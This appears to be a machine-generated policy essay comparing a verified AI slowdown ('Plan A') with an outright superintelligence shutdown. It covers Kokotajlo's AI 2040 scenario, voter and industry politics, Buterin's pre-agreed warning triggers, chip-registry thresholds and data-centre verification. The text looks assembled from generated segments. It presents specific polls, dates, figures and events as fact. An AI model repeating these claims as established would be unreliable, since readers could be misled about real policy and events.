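Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly roundup of AI news, comments that it is suddenly "not so crazy to think such a thing might pass". Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, but a ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

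*AI 2040* leaves the decision to whoever becomes president in 2029. That may be too late, because Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, when Trump will still be in office.

Congress can restrain American companies even though it can't negotiate with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regrets writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal. Hawks say America can't regulate its companies until China agrees to do the same, but Kokotajlo thinks a deal is more likely once America has a good version of the rules working at home. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that domestic restraints would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

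According to Hamamoto, the post's options include a temporary pause, a rule that 70% of compute must serve outside customers, and a ban on using any model less than nine months old to automate AI research. In September Kokotajlo suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the leading labs cut the share of compute they spend on AI research from about half to about 10%. If China depends on American progress as much as he believes, America would lose little of its lead by adopting these rules. If it doesn't, America would be accepting limits now that it could have offered later in exchange for Chinese ones.

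### Voters and companies

A shutdown is easier to explain than Plan A. The president who chooses it in *AI 2040* says, "What we need is for nobody to build god." Kokotajlo admitted to Lawfare that Plan A is hard to sum up in a slogan, and suggested "verified slowdown" and "transparent, cautious scale-up".

Many voters seem willing to consider either plan. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) cites a poll, found through the journalism institute Poynter, in which 68% of people backed a bill to slow AI down. It also cites an Axios report that presents the new name, "super intelligence", as part of an effort by Trump and chief executives to "shed AI's toxic branding". The poll is second-hand evidence about one bill, and people who want slower AI may still not want Chinese inspectors in Virginia. The poll suggests that the public would not be the main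 obstacle to a slowdown, but it doesn't show which plan people would prefer.

Plan A could lose those voters later. In the scenario's current version, the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. In July, Kokotajlo discussed a version in which only 8% of Americans had paid work by 2036–37. The economic commentator James Pethokoukis doubts that people would accept such a collapse. The citizen's dividend is meant to make up for lost wages, but workers would have to believe in it before receiving any money. A shutdown would protect most jobs from future AI, though not from the models that companies already sell.

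Semafor's columnist thinks Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders set aside politics and greed. But he suspects its promise of prosperity might persuade more people than fear has. Kokotajlo replied that his team had aimed for careful analysis and would probably annoy many people with "clumsy framing". He hoped others could make the ideas more attractive.

Companies have different interests from voters, and from one another. Plan A would let AI developers keep training and selling models but make them publish their most valuable secrets. Chipmakers would profit greatly because the world would buy far more chips. Under the scenario's version of Plan S, developers could go on selling existing models, and moving chips from training to serving customers would roughly double the amount of AI people could use. But investors have paid for much more capable AI than the existing models,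 and a cap on chip production would hurt chipmakers badly. The industry would therefore unite against a shutdown but might split over Plan A.

Some people in the industry already want a slower pace. IFP says more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies have signed July's statement on pacing automated research. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says democratic processes, not any single lab or company, should decide how fast AI advances. Kokotajlo was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic both called the employees' request reasonable. Publishing their algorithms would be a much bigger step for the companies, and halting would be bigger still.

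Raymond Arnold of LessWrong doubts that a shutdown would be harder to win agreement to than Plan A, since he sees it as only two or three steps further. Nobody expects governments to adopt either plan all at once, he says, so campaigners would start with whatever cooperation they could get and build on it. He suspects that people who disagree are comparing a skilful campaign for Plan A with a clumsy one for a shutdown. They may have reason to think a shutdown's supporters would be clumsy, but anyone skilful enough to win agreement to Plan A could aim for a shutdown instead.

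A defender of Plan A replied that a shutdown is probably a bit harder to achieve. He said even this isn't obvious, because a shutdown would appeal more to people who dislike technology, while Plan A would automate much of the economy. He doesn't base his preference for Plan A on the politics.

Arnold's argument is strong for the early steps, when governments are counting chips and letting in inspectors, but it gets weaker as Plan A goes on. After five years, chipmakers would be far richer and millions of people would live on a dividend funded by fees on chips and robots. The remaining steps to a shutdown, even if few, would take away the benefits that had kept everyone in the deal. Someone who wants a shutdown should therefore try to switch to it during Plan A's first pause, before the boom begins.

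### Agreeing in advance on the warning signs

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree on what would change their minds. Vitalik Buterin proposed a list of events that would make a slowdown acceptable, including high unemployment, a "super-pandemic" or an incident involving small killer drones. If enough of these events happened within a set time, everyone who had signed the list would become much more open to a slowdown or a pause.

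Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 2% chance that enough events will happen to trigger a slowdown, and a worried person thinks there is a 60% chance. For the sceptic, the expected burden is about a fiftieth of that of an immediate slowdown, while the worried person thinks a slowdown is more likely than not, so both have reason to sign. If the events did happen, it would be harder to dismiss the demand for a slowdown as an attempt to change the criteria.

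Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep such an agreement. OpenAI's quick return to releasing models after the break-in at Hugging Face gives his doubt some support. A promise to be open-minded would be even easier to get out of than OpenAI's pledge to stop development. Buterin himself suspects that the proposal is naive, though he thinks the same of every existing plan for superintelligence.

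Congress could make the promise firmer by passing a law whose limits took effect automatically once an independent body confirmed that the events had happened. Opponents would then have to repeal a law instead of blocking one. The events would also have to come early enough, so a doubling in the speed of AI progress would be a more useful trigger than mass unemployment, but it is harder to measure. METR's best estimate for Anthropic was already about double, but the range was 1.3 to 3 times, so a company that wanted to carry on could argue that the trigger hadn't been reached.

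### Steps that serve both plans

Governments can start preparing for both plans before choosing between them. Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for, because even a partial or badly run version would be useful. In the one-page summary they wrote for policymakers in September, his co-authors asked for more openness from companies, more AI experts in government, records of who owns chips, enforcement of existing export controls and research on verification. Apart from export controls, which China resents, these measures should help with almost any agreement.

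However, chip records good enough for Plan A would miss many of the clusters that a shutdown would need to find. In *AI 2040*, governments begin with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $100 million, and within a year they account for every company with more than about 2,800. MIRI's treaty would apply to anyone with more than 16. The missing sales would be hard to reconstruct years later, so if governments want to keep both options open, they should record the smaller sales now.

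Verification research needs less adjustment, since both plans depend on showing that a data centre is not being used to train a model secretly. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that engineers could already be building devices for inspectors, kits that limit a data centre to running finished models, and tools for auditing data centres without exposing private data. He thinks AI companies should set up divisions to do this.

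IFP recommends that America use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical skills together. A sensible first project would be to equip one data centre in each country for verification and invite the other side's engineers to try to cheat.
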